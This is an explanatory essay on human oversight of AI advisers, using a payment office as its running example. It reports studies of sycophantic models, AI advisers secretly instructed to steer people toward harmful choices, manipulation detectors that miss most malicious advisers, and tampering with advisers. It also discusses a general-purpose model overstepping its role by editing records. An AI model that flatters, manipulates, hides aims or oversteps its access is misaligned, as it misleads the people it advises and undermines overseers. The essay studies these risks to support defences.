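On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev passenger jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb at almost the same time as an air traffic controller told them to descend, according to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era*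 (2008). On the cockpit recording, one crew member points out that the system says "climb", and another answers that the controller is guiding them down. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and also descended.

TCAS could only give instructions, and they worked only if both crews obeyed. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that BFU criticised the Swiss air traffic service most widely, but also found the international rules on responding to TCAS instructions ambiguous. Yet in a passage the article quotes, BFU explains that the system's design requires crews to follow the instruction. The sensors worked, but nobody had made it clear enough whether TCAS or the controller took priority. The payment office could have the same problem if the AI holds a payment and a manager tells the officer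 to release it. The company needs to decide in advance who can lift a hold, especially since the "manager" could be an impostor.

Auto GCAS, a system on American fighter aircraft, goes further by taking control and pulling the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot fatalities to flying a controllable aircraft into terrain. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes and credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a later count of 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Both organisations helped develop the system, and their counts of rescues don't include any occasions when it pulled up needlessly.

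The machine's authority makes sense here because the pilot may be unconscious or disoriented and there may be no time to ask. According to Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that runs its fighter fleet, the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a crash. By that point, a pilot who was flying low on purpose would normally have pulled up. The danger is a physical fact, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can also override the system.

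The Boeing 737 MAX shows how badly automatic intervention can go wrong. Its MCAS software could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019, it did so repeatedly because of false readings from a single sensor. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an EU watchdog, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that pilots had too little information and training, and that they hesitated or struggled to override the software. The EDPS describes this partly as overreliance on automation. That seems to describe Boeing's assumptions better than the pilots' behaviour, since the pilots were trying to counteract the software.

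MCAS and Auto GCAS could both move the aircraft without permission, so their amount of authority doesn't explain why their results differed. MCAS relied on one sensor, took an action that was deadly when the reading was wrong, and kept repeating it after the pilots resisted. A payment gate could share these faults. If the AI checks payments against a supplier database and one supplier's record is wrong, it will hold every genuine invoice from that supplier. The officer needs to see which record caused the hold, and a confirmed telephone call should end the hold permanently.

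### The case against machine vetoes

A company that lets a machine block payments exposes its work to the machine's mistakes. An officer with poor judgment affects one office, but faulty software can refuse valid payments in thousands of offices on the same morning. Attackers can also exploit the machine, for example by sending forged requests in a rival supplier's name until it starts holding that supplier's genuine invoices.

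Vetoes also cause trouble in emergencies, when the right decision may look unusual. If a warehouse floods, the company may need to pay an unknown contractor a large sum within the hour. A machine that nobody can overrule would stop that payment, but one that the officer can overrule alone gives little protection against an impostor who has already convinced her. Maggetti's two-person override is a reasonable compromise if the two people check the request independently.

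A machine with more authority may also go beyond it. If the company let a general-purpose AI model act freely in its payment system, the model might not only hold suspicious payments but also change supplier records or contact outsiders to try to prevent fraud.

This is a strong reason not to give a general-purpose model open-ended control, but it hardly counts against a narrow gate. The model doesn't need access to the payment system to stop a payment. It can send a suspicion score to a small conventional program that can hold a payment for up to one working day and do nothing else. The model can still be wrong, but a mistaken hold would delay a payment by at most one working day.

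The 737 MAX suggests another objection, which is that people may not understand a veto well enough to contest it. The company can reduce this problem by letting the AI stop payments only under conditions that staff can verify, such as an amount above a set limit going to a new bank account. The AI could still warn about subtler patterns, but it could not stop a payment because of them alone.

### When advice becomes the decision

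A machine with no formal power can still determine decisions in practice if people almost always follow its advice. EDPS calls this "quasi-automation" and advises organisations to treat a system as if it acted alone when their staff rely heavily on its recommendations. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to estimate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool's estimates.

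People may follow a machine because they lack time, information or permission to do anything else. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories of support. Advisers could formally overrule it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices. EDPS reports that targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without properly reviewing them.

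Military targeting aids raise the same concern, with lives at stake. Messmer cites reports that Israel's Lavender system, which identifies people as possible targets, has a high error rate and that its operators did not have enough time to verify its recommendations. She points out that the Patriot missile accidents of 2003, described earlier, also happened under human supervision. Her account of Lavender is brief and secondhand, so we can't tell from it how often operators accepted wrong targets. But a formal right to refuse offers very little protection if an operator has only seconds to decide and sees only the machine's output.

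Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer decide to launch nuclear weapons. But he points out that a fully automated chain could process the sensor data and give a national leader a confident recommendation. The leader would technically be "in the loop" but would have no other information to judge the recommendation by.

The EDPS, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, lists four conditions for effective oversight. The person needs a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the system's output, real freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. The finance officer meets the first three if she can stop a payment, see the company's records and disagree with the AI without risking her job. If her bonus depends on clearing 200 requests a day, the company has undermined the fourth condition and probably the third.

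### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid this rule by having an employee approve each decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. The court held that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Chiodo and colleagues read the ruling as applying because the lender's staff considered no other data relevant to creditworthiness.

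Under the ruling, a score's actual influence on a decision matters more than who signs the final document. Not all advice counts as an automated decision, and there is still room to dispute how much reliance is too much. In the payment office, Article 22 would rarely matter for invoices between companies, but it might if the AI led the company to stop paying a self-employed person who depended on the money.

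Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. Many uses in biometrics, law enforcement and employment count as high-risk, but an internal payment-fraud detector probably does not.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. A company that buys a high-risk system today should still plan for them, because screens, powers and staff are hard to rearrange later.

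Chiodo and colleagues argue that both laws leave too much open because they call for "meaningful" or "effective" human involvement without specifying which arrangements provide it. Overseers are also supposed to protect people's fundamental rights, which they can hardly do if they see only a risk score. EDPS describes a study of 1,400 hiring and lending professionals that supports this doubt. Participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

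### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who cannot prevent a bad decision can still take the blame for it. The law review article *Humans in the Loop* discusses two terms for this. A "liability sponge" is a person who absorbs legal and moral responsibility despite having had little influence. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame and so protects the technology and those who built or bought it, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver. *Humans in the Loop* accepts that a person may fairly be held responsible if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision.

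Chiodo and colleagues apply this criticism to the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Arizona detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software misclassified her for most of that time and warned the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at her phone. Prosecutors charged her but not Uber, although investigators had also found a poor safety culture at the company.

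The safety driver was at fault for not watching the road, and she might have stopped the car if she had. But Uber had asked her to monitor a car that needed nothing from her for 19 minutes, a task that people do badly, as Bainbridge had explained 35 years earlier. It seems fair to hold both responsible for what each could have prevented. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could divide liability as a British court did in 2006 for workers who developed cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Each employer paid in proportion to its share of the exposure, even though nobody could prove which one had caused the disease.

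Dividing responsibility gets harder when a person and a machine work closely together. Chiodo and colleagues argue that exchanging many messages with an AI gives a person more influence on the result but unavoidably makes it harder to trace who caused an error. The payment officer avoids some of this difficulty by recording her own verdict before she sees the AI's. An investigator can then tell whether she missed the fraud herself or changed her mind on the AI's advice.

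The public may not divide blame so carefully. Maggetti cites experiments in which people blamed judges more for a sentencing mistake if the judges had used AI advice. An officer who expects the same treatment may hide her use of the AI, or always follow its advice so she can at least say she obeyed the system.

To avoid this, the company can make each person responsible for the powers they hold. The manager who sets the threshold is responsible for genuine payments that the AI holds. The officer is responsible for a payment she releases against a warning, if she had the time and the records to check it. If the company gives her 20 seconds per request, whoever set that limit should be responsible for the frauds she misses.

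## Preventing the machine from misleading the person it advises

Rules about who can lift a hold and who takes the blame for a bad payment depend on the AI giving the finance officer an honest assessment. But its training may have biased its advice, or someone who gains from her decisions may have influenced it.

### Why a trusted adviser is a target

An impostor who deceives the officer gets one payment, but one who can influence her AI may get every payment he asks for without having to persuade her. The more she relies on the AI, the more he gains from influencing it. In the earlier example, she followed its verdict on 953 of 1,000 doubtful requests.

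The AI's accidental errors also make it harder to notice errors that someone caused deliberately. It misjudged 100 of those 1,000 requests. If someone made it approve five more forgeries, the count would rise to 105, but chance alone typically moves the count by nine or ten from one batch to the next. The company would learn more by checking who gained from the errors, because accidental ones seldom keep favouring the same payee.

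An adviser can become misleading for four reasons, which call for different safeguards:

- **Flattery.** Developers train AI models partly on people's ratings of their answers. People like agreement, so a model can learn to agree with them even though nobody intended it to.
- **The provider's interests.** A bank that supplies the payment AI might make it recommend the bank's own paid services.
- **Tampering.** An outsider might alter the AI, its instructions or the information it reads. The information is the most exposed of these, because the AI has to read messages from strangers.
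- **The AI's own aims.** Training might leave an AI with a goal that nobody chose, and it might mislead people to pursue that goal. This is the most speculative of the four. In the experiments on hidden aims described below, researchers gave the AI its aim.

### Flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' average was higher by 48, apparently in percentage points. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements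 about harmful or dishonest acts, one of which described a plan to paste a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

In one of three experiments on flattery, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds of chat. Half got a model that endorsed their actions, and the others got one that disapproved. On seven-point scales, the first group rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

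Some of these participants may have been in the right. Nobody received a neutral reply, so the gap combines the effect of flattery with the effect of criticism. But the other two experiments used invented conflicts in which most observers had blamed the person, and they found larger effects on judgment.

Those two experiments also tested some obvious remedies. Flattery affected people's judgments about as much when the reply was cold and machine-like as when it was warm. Telling participants that an AI had written the reply made them trust it less but didn't significantly reduce its influence. So a warning label on the officer's screen would probably achieve little.

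The company could instead give the AI less opportunity to flatter the officer. If she writes "this looks fine to me, can you confirm?", she reveals which answer would please her. The AI should give its verdict without seeing hers, as a second reader does. The company should also judge the AI by checking its verdicts against which payments turned out to be genuine, not by how helpful the officer found it. If she rates its answers and the provider trains it on those ratings, it may gradually learn to agree with her.

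### Advisers with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people an AI adviser for either purchases or emotional problems. Each participant worked through three invented scenarios, each with one good option and three harmful ones, and rated the options before and after talking to the AI. One version of the AI tried to help. Another had secret instructions to promote a harmful option, and a third had the same instructions plus psychological tactics such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

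On emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the secretly instructed AI, 41.5% with the version that was also given tactics, and 12.8% with the helpful one. On purchases, the rate was about 60% with each manipulative version. The paper gives the helpful version's rate as 28.3% in one place and 35.8% in another, but the difference is large either way. People switched to the best purchase in about 5% of cases with the manipulative versions and 31.7% with the helpful one.

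In the purchase scenarios, 86.8% of participants found the secretly instructed AI helpful, and only 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. Adding the psychological tactics did not increase the number of harmful switches, but it raised the share of people who mentioned a motive to 28.9%. An adviser that simply favours one option may therefore be harder to notice than one that also uses these tactics.

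The participants had no money at stake and no records to consult. The finance officer could look up a supplier's past invoices, which should make her harder to mislead about facts. But the result is still strong evidence that user satisfaction is a poor test of an AI's loyalty. If a provider quietly made the payment AI favour the provider's own services, most employees might still say in a staff survey that they found it helpful.

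### How persuasive AI has become

A misleading adviser does more harm if it is very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled people in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

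The human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best of the more skilled groups. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in attitudes compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
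| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching* | 9.7 | 4.1 |

*This lead is over the AI in the coaching experiment alone.

In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

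The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount of information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), an earlier paper that summarizes the field, likewise describes large experiments in which facts mattered more than tailoring messages to the individual, although some research has found that tailoring helps too.

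Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to think that the partner had "lied or made things up". An officer who trusts her own sense of when an AI is making things up will therefore probably miss many false claims.

She has an advantage over these participants because she can check many claims about a payment against records, but she can't check 37 of them in the time she has. The company could limit the AI to three claims per request, each linked to a record she can open. In the experiment, restricting both length and speed made the AI 4.2 points less persuasive, though the design can't show which restriction mattered more. A limit would also make the AI less informative when it is honest, so the company should let her ask for more.

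Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters a good deal for political opinions, but it would not help the payment office, where a payment may go out within the hour.

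Debaters who had lost to an AI spent eight hours studying it, and could see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They improved by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The coaching taught them to persuade, so it didn't test whether people can learn to resist persuasion.

### Detecting a disloyal adviser

A company might use a second AI to read its AI adviser's conversations and look for manipulation. Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) tried this in a research hackathon project, *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*. Language models played both the advisers and the users in eight kinds of decision. Some advisers had instructions to steer users towards a worse choice.

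One simulated user was deciding whether to report misconduct at work. The adviser praised his father's integrity, described how reporting might leave him stuck in a dead-end job or unemployed, then reassured him that a quieter approach would protect his career and his dog's food supply. Advisers that planned their approach before the conversation won more agreement and looked less manipulative to the detector.

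When the detector had to answer yes or no, it raised almost no false alarms but missed 73% of the malicious advisers on average. When it scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and any score above a low threshold counted as manipulation, it missed 20%. The low false-alarm rate applies to the yes-or-no version and may not hold for the more sensitive scoring version. Both results come from old models and simulated users.

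An alarm from a detector like the yes-or-no version would be useful, but the absence of an alarm would be only weak evidence that the adviser is safe. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its adviser is malicious. If the detector checks one conversation, misses 73% of malicious advisers and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance only to 7.5%. Checking more conversations would help if the detector's misses were independent of each other, but it would probably miss a subtle adviser repeatedly.

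Detection was most accurate for financial decisions, perhaps because misleading investment claims and pressure to act are easy to recognise. That is mildly encouraging for the payment office. But an adviser that has been tampered with can rate one forged request as genuine without pressuring the officer, and a detector of manipulative language would miss this because the rating contains no such language.

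### Studying manipulation to defend against it

A more ambitious proposal is to have AI search for ways to manipulate people, so that people and software can learn to recognise these techniques before a hostile AI uses them. Companies do something similar when they pay security experts to break into their computers.

Researchers would first train one AI to persuade volunteers of both true and false claims. A second AI would study the conversations and describe each technique clearly enough for a person to recognise it. Researchers would then train narrower detectors to spot those techniques, and people would check a random sample of the detectors' findings. Next, the persuading AI would have to persuade volunteers who have the detectors' help, which would force it to find new techniques for the detectors to learn. Repeating this with each new generation of models might keep the detectors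 slightly ahead of the AI advisers people use.

Researchers have the persuading AI argue for both true and false claims to learn which techniques favour the truth. An emotional appeal may work equally well for either, while inviting the listener to check a public record works much better for a true claim. If detectors point out both kinds of technique, an honest adviser has a reason to use those that favour the truth, because they make its honesty easier to recognise.

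Cross-examination could supplement the detectors. Suppose the AI recommends a supplier and gives fast delivery as its reason. The company can edit a copy of the file to say that the supplier delivers slowly, leave everything else unchanged, and ask again. If the AI still recommends that supplier just as strongly, fast delivery was probably not its real reason.

The research could also do harm, because a list of techniques that work on most people would be valuable to fraudsters and propagandists. The techniques would be dangerous until defences spread, which takes time. Some manipulation may be too specific to its setting to appear in any general list, or too complicated for people to understand. If deceptive advice is rare, most of the detectors' warnings will probably be false, like most of the payment alarms.

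A deeper objection is that the training requires claims that researchers already know to be true or false. Philosophy has few such claims, and philosophers don't agree on what separates a good argument from a manipulative one. If some forms of deception work only on philosophical questions, detectors trained on other subjects won't learn to catch them, and researchers can't train detectors on philosophy because they can't label the examples.

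One reply is that people learn habits of reasoning in subjects where they can discover their mistakes, then apply them in subjects where they can't. Someone who has seen a factual argument fail because a word changed meaning halfway through can look for the same fault in an argument about ethics. The detectors could do the same. But philosophical reasoning may also involve abilities that nobody can learn from factual questions, in which case the detectors would miss any faults that take those abilities to notice.

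The objection seems right about the method's limits, but the method is still valuable because most of the officer's work involves questions with definite answers, such as whether a bank account belongs to a supplier. If she asks the AI whether to pay the struggling supplier early, a detector could flag a false statement about the supplier's finances, but it could not tell her whether the AI had led her to a bad view of loyalty. On such questions, she would do better to use the AI for facts and discuss the values with people the decision will affect.

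### Choosing the adviser independently

The simplest protection against a provider's interests is to not let people who gain from the advice choose the adviser. A purchasing manager should not select or configure the AI that reviews his suppliers, and a bank that earns fees on transfers should not supply the AI that recommends transfers. A company also needs to know who can change the AI's instructions after it buys the system.

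Complete independence may be impossible, because few companies build the most capable models. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a dispute have equal access to persuasive AI, the supplier can decide which positions the AI will argue for. A company can choose a supplier with no stake in its payments, but it can't easily find one with no interests at all. Choosing an independent supplier also doesn't prevent flattery, since even a disinterested supplier may have trained its model on users' ratings.

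### Why two advisers may count as little more than one

Using several advisers protects the officer only to the extent that they fail in different cases. Let q be the share of forged requests that each of two advisers wrongly rates as genuine, and ρ the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 for unrelated mistakes to 1 for identical ones. The share of forgeries that both get wrong is

q² + ρ·q·(1 − q)

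Suppose that each adviser misjudges 20% of forged requests and 20% of genuine ones, that the same correlation applies to both, and that half of the doubtful requests are forged.

| Correlation between mistakes | Forgeries both approve, out of 100 | Chance that a request is genuine when both approve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 86% |
| 1 | 20 | 80% |

If the two advisers make identical mistakes, the second adds no information, so an officer should be 80% sure after two approvals, just as she would be after one. But seeing two approvals may make her feel 94% sure. She would then think the chance of fraud is 6% when it is really 20%, and the second adviser would have made her less careful without making the payment any safer.

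Two advisers that share a model tend to make similar mistakes, even if they come from different vendors. A forged message that fools one is likely to fool the other, and anyone who tampers with the shared model affects both. Giving them the same instructions and company records increases the overlap. If someone has changed a supplier's bank account in the company's database, every adviser that relies on the database will approve a forged invoice that lists the new account.

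Using different models should help, but they can still share faults. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from seven developers and found that flattery was widespread, presumably because the developers had trained them in similar ways. If the officer tells three such models what she hopes to hear and they agree with her, that is weak evidence that she is right.

The company can estimate the overlap by running both advisers on old requests whose outcomes it knows and counting the mistakes they share. But an attacker will look for the cases where both fail, so the average overlap may understate the risk. Phoning the supplier usually adds more protection than another model, because the call doesn't depend on the same software or records.

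### Sources and logs

An officer who can open the records is more likely to catch a false verdict, whether it came from tampering or a mistake. The records protect her less when the AI selects them, because it can leave some out, so they should supplement, not replace, the fixed facts on her screen.

Logs help the company find what the employee missed. A useful log contains her question, the records the AI read, its instructions, the model version, its full answer and her decision. Neither the provider nor anyone in the payment office should be able to change it. An outside auditor can then look for payees who benefit from the AI's mistakes, or check whether its advice changed after somebody edited its instructions.

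An audit happens after the money has gone, so it protects people by deterring insiders and stopping repeated abuse. Auditors can also be persuaded, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with aims of its own could try to influence the people who audit it. Auditors should therefore examine payments and outcomes before they read the AI's account of its reasons. The private and commercial information in such logs is a reason to restrict who can read them, but a poor reason to give only the provider access.

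### When a human adviser anticipates the client's AI

Someone who consults both an AI and a human expert may not get two independent opinions. Many people use the same few chatbots, so the expert may be able to predict the AI's recommendation by asking one himself. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models what happens when the expert can predict it.

In the model, a client has to estimate a number. She starts with her own estimate m, which has a weight of 1. The expert recommends x, to which she gives weight e, and her AI recommends s, to which she gives weight k. Her decision is a weighted average:

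- without the AI: (m + e·x) / (1 + e)
- with the AI: (m + e·x + k·s) / (1 + e + k)

The expert wants her decision to be as close as possible to a target g, which may be the truth or whatever suits him. He knows her weights and the AI's answer, but he knows only the probability p that she will consult the AI. He therefore chooses x to minimise the average squared distance between her decision and g. The solution is

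x = g + (g − m)/e + Δ·(g − s)

where

Δ = p·k·(1 + e)² / (e·[(1 − p)·(1 + e + k)² + p·(1 + e)²])

The second term in the formula for x corrects for her initial estimate, and the third counteracts the AI's figure. If the AI's figure is too low for his purposes, he recommends one that is too high.

Suppose the finance officer has to decide how much money to set aside for a dispute with a supplier. Her own first estimate is €100,000, and an outside accountant also wants her to set aside that amount. There is a 50% chance that she asks her AI, which would suggest €60,000. She gives equal weight to her own estimate, the accountant's recommendation and, if she asks for it, the AI's suggestion. Δ is then about 0.31, so the accountant recommends €112,300. She sets aside about €106,200 if she doesn't ask the AI and about €90,800 if she does.

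If the accountant had been certain that she would ask, he would have recommended €140,000, and the average would have been exactly €100,000. He can also get the result he wants if he is certain that she won't ask. He does worst when he is unsure, and in this example his expected loss is greatest when there is a 60% chance that she will ask. The loss also grows as she gives the AI more weight relative to her own estimate and his advice combined.

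The accountant may be acting in her interest. If €100,000 is the right amount, his exaggeration brings her decision closer to it on average than a frank answer would. But he could use the same calculation to steer her toward a target chosen to increase his fees. In both cases he gives her a figure he doesn't believe, and a colleague who later reads only his report will take €112,300 as his professional opinion.

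Liu and Sinchaisri derived this result mathematically and did not test whether real advisers behave this way. The client in their model never suspects that the expert has adjusted his figure. A more suspicious client would discount the figure, and the expert might then exaggerate further. Real advisers also know much less about their clients' habits than the expert in the model does, and professional rules may keep them from distorting their advice.

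In the model, advisers who can't change their recommendation can instead spend money on becoming more trusted, for instance through certification. Wider use of personal AI tends to make this spending more worthwhile when the AI pulls clients far from the adviser's target, and less worthwhile when the AI already brings them close to it. The adviser in the model can also be a company's own AI, which might learn to exaggerate because employees check its advice against their personal chatbots.

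If an expert adjusts his advice to offset the AI's, the two opinions are no longer independent, even though one comes from a person. An officer consulting an accountant, for example, can make this more difficult by asking for the calculation behind his figure, since an inflated total is harder to defend line by line. She can also use an AI that works from company files he has never seen, so he can't reproduce its answer by asking a public chatbot the same question.

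## Testing the system before and during use

The company has to test its officers and the AI together, before launch and for as long as the system runs. Even if it chooses the AI adviser and sets the thresholds carefully, it can't know in advance how the officers will behave with the finished system.

### The order of the tests

1. Measure the officers alone. Before any of them has used the AI, each officer judges a random half of a set of past requests. The company has already established which were genuine without using the AI, for instance by calling the suppliers.
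2. Run the AI alone on the whole set.
3. Test officers and AI together. The officers judge the half they haven't seen, and a random draw decides which officers get the AI's advice. Those without it show how much of any improvement comes from practice.
4. Run the system on live payments, with some planted errors.
5. Keep sampling after launch. Each month, someone outside the payment office verifies a random sample of approved and refused requests, including those that raised no alarm. When the supplier changes the model, the company repeats the second and third steps.

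The company first tests the officers without the AI, because using an AI may change how people work without it. If the company tested them only after launch, a loss of skill would make the AI look more helpful than it is.

The test also needs enough requests that the AI gets wrong. An AI that is right on 90% of doubtful requests will make about 20 mistakes in 200. If the officers correct 4 of them, their true correction rate could plausibly be from 6% to 44%. The company can add more requests that the AI misjudges, then use the formula for joint accuracy to reweight the results to match the real mix of requests. But officers who see the AI fail every few minutes will probably trust it less than they would in ordinary work, which is one reason for the live run.

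### Measuring how people use advice

If an officer records one verdict before seeing the AI's and another afterwards, the company can calculate three measures:

- Acceptance of right advice is the share of cases in which she switched to the AI's verdict, out of those where she was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Rejection of wrong advice is the share in which she kept her verdict, out of those where she was right at first and the AI was wrong.
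- Influence is the increase in her agreement with the AI once she has seen its advice, after a correction for chance.

In the earlier example of 1,000 doubtful requests, the officer accepted 83% of correct advice and rejected 33% of wrong advice. The dermatology physicians described earlier accepted 64% of correct advice and rejected 65% of wrong advice, so they were more likely than she was to reject advice, whether it was right or wrong.

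The correction for chance is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the officer and the AI each call half of the doubtful requests genuine. They would then agree on 50% by chance. Her first verdicts matched the AI's on 78% of requests, which gives a score of 0.56. Her final verdicts matched on 95.3%, which gives 0.91. The AI's influence is the difference, 0.35. Correcting for chance matters even more for ordinary payments, because two people who each approve 99% of requests without reading them will agree about 98% of the time.

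Influence measures how far the AI moved her, but not whether she moved in the right direction, so the company needs all three measures.

### What a high agreement rate hides

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, applied measures like these to four experiments in which clinicians judged a case, saw an AI's advice and judged the case again. The AI was right 70% to 80% of the time, depending on the experiment. The participants were 274 specialists and trainees watching video of the bowel, 21 medical professionals reading heart traces (ECGs), 7 orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays and 12 radiologists reading knee MRI scans.

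| Experiment | Final verdicts matching the AI's | Verdicts changed after advice | Influence | Odds of rejecting a needed correction, relative to accepting one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel video | 81% | 8% | 0.13 | 1.90 |
| ECG | 79% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| X-ray | 72% | 24% | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| MRI | 71% | 6% | 0.00 | 6.94 |

The X-ray and MRI groups agreed with the AI almost equally often but responded to its corrections in opposite ways. When the AI was right and they were wrong, the orthopaedists usually accepted the correction, while the radiologists usually rejected it. Most of the radiologists' agreement with the AI didn't come from its advice. They were right 79% of the time on their own and the AI was right 80% of the time, so if their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, they would have agreed with it on about 67% of scans without seeing its answers.

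Some of these figures are uncertain. The X-ray experiment had only 12 images. The MRI group's overall influence of 0.00 is lower than any of the subgroup values Campagner and colleagues report (0.03 to 0.18), which suggests an error or a difference in calculation. But the radiologists changed few verdicts, which also indicates that the AI had little effect on them.

Campagner and colleagues also combine several patterns into a score for "appropriate reliance". No experiment scored above 0.52, and they conclude that there is much room for improvement. That seems doubtful, because when the person and the AI are both right from the start, the score counts a success only if the person becomes more confident. A radiologist who was already certain can't become more confident, and so gets a lower score.

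### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose a careful team and a careless team each review 2,000 requests with an AI that is right on 95% of them. Both teams accept its advice 95% of the time, but the careful team rejects only wrong advice, while the careless team rejects advice at random.

| | Careful team | Careless team |
|---|---|---|
| Advice rejected | 100 | 100 |
| Right advice rejected, out of 1,900 | 0 | 95 |
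| Wrong advice rejected, out of 100 | 100 | 5 |
| Correct decisions, out of 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,810 |
| Seeded errors rejected, out of 40 | 40 | 2 |

The AI alone would make 100 mistakes, while the careful team makes none and the careless team makes 190. A manager who sees only that each team overruled the AI 100 times cannot tell the teams apart, because nobody knows yet which advice was wrong.

The last row shows the result if the company adds 40 seeded errors, cases in which it has planted wrong advice. The company knows the right answer to each, so it can see the difference as soon as the teams have handled them.

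### Planting errors safely

To seed an error in the payment office, an auditor writes a forged request and makes the screen show the verdict "genuine". If an officer approves the request, a later block stops the money from leaving. The auditor also needs forgeries for which the AI shows no verdict, to test for omission errors. Some genuine requests should carry a false warning, because otherwise an officer who refused everything would get a perfect score.

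A few planted errors can be enough to identify a team as careless as the one in the example, but detecting smaller differences requires more. If officers catch 18 of 20, their true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. If they catch 60 of 60, the company can be fairly confident that they miss fewer than 5%. Both figures apply only to the kinds of error the company planted.

Seeding also changes the work it measures. With 20 real frauds among 10,000 requests, adding 40 forgeries triples the number of fraudulent requests that officers see. This may keep them alert, but the results then come from officers who know that tests are common. If the company stops seeding, it can't assume that the officers will stay as careful.

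Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that someone who misses one should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people start trying to score well on it. An officer who fears for her bonus may spend her time looking for signs of a test, such as a supplier name that the auditor always uses.

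A hospital should not plant wrong advice about a patient who is waiting for treatment. It can use archived cases instead, though clinicians may behave differently if they realise that no patient is at risk.

### An adversary who adapts

Seeded errors test whether officers catch the mistakes an auditor thought of, but a real impostor changes his approach when it fails. A system that blocks every forged request from last year may have learned only to recognize the wording of those requests, so it could miss forgeries that are worded differently.

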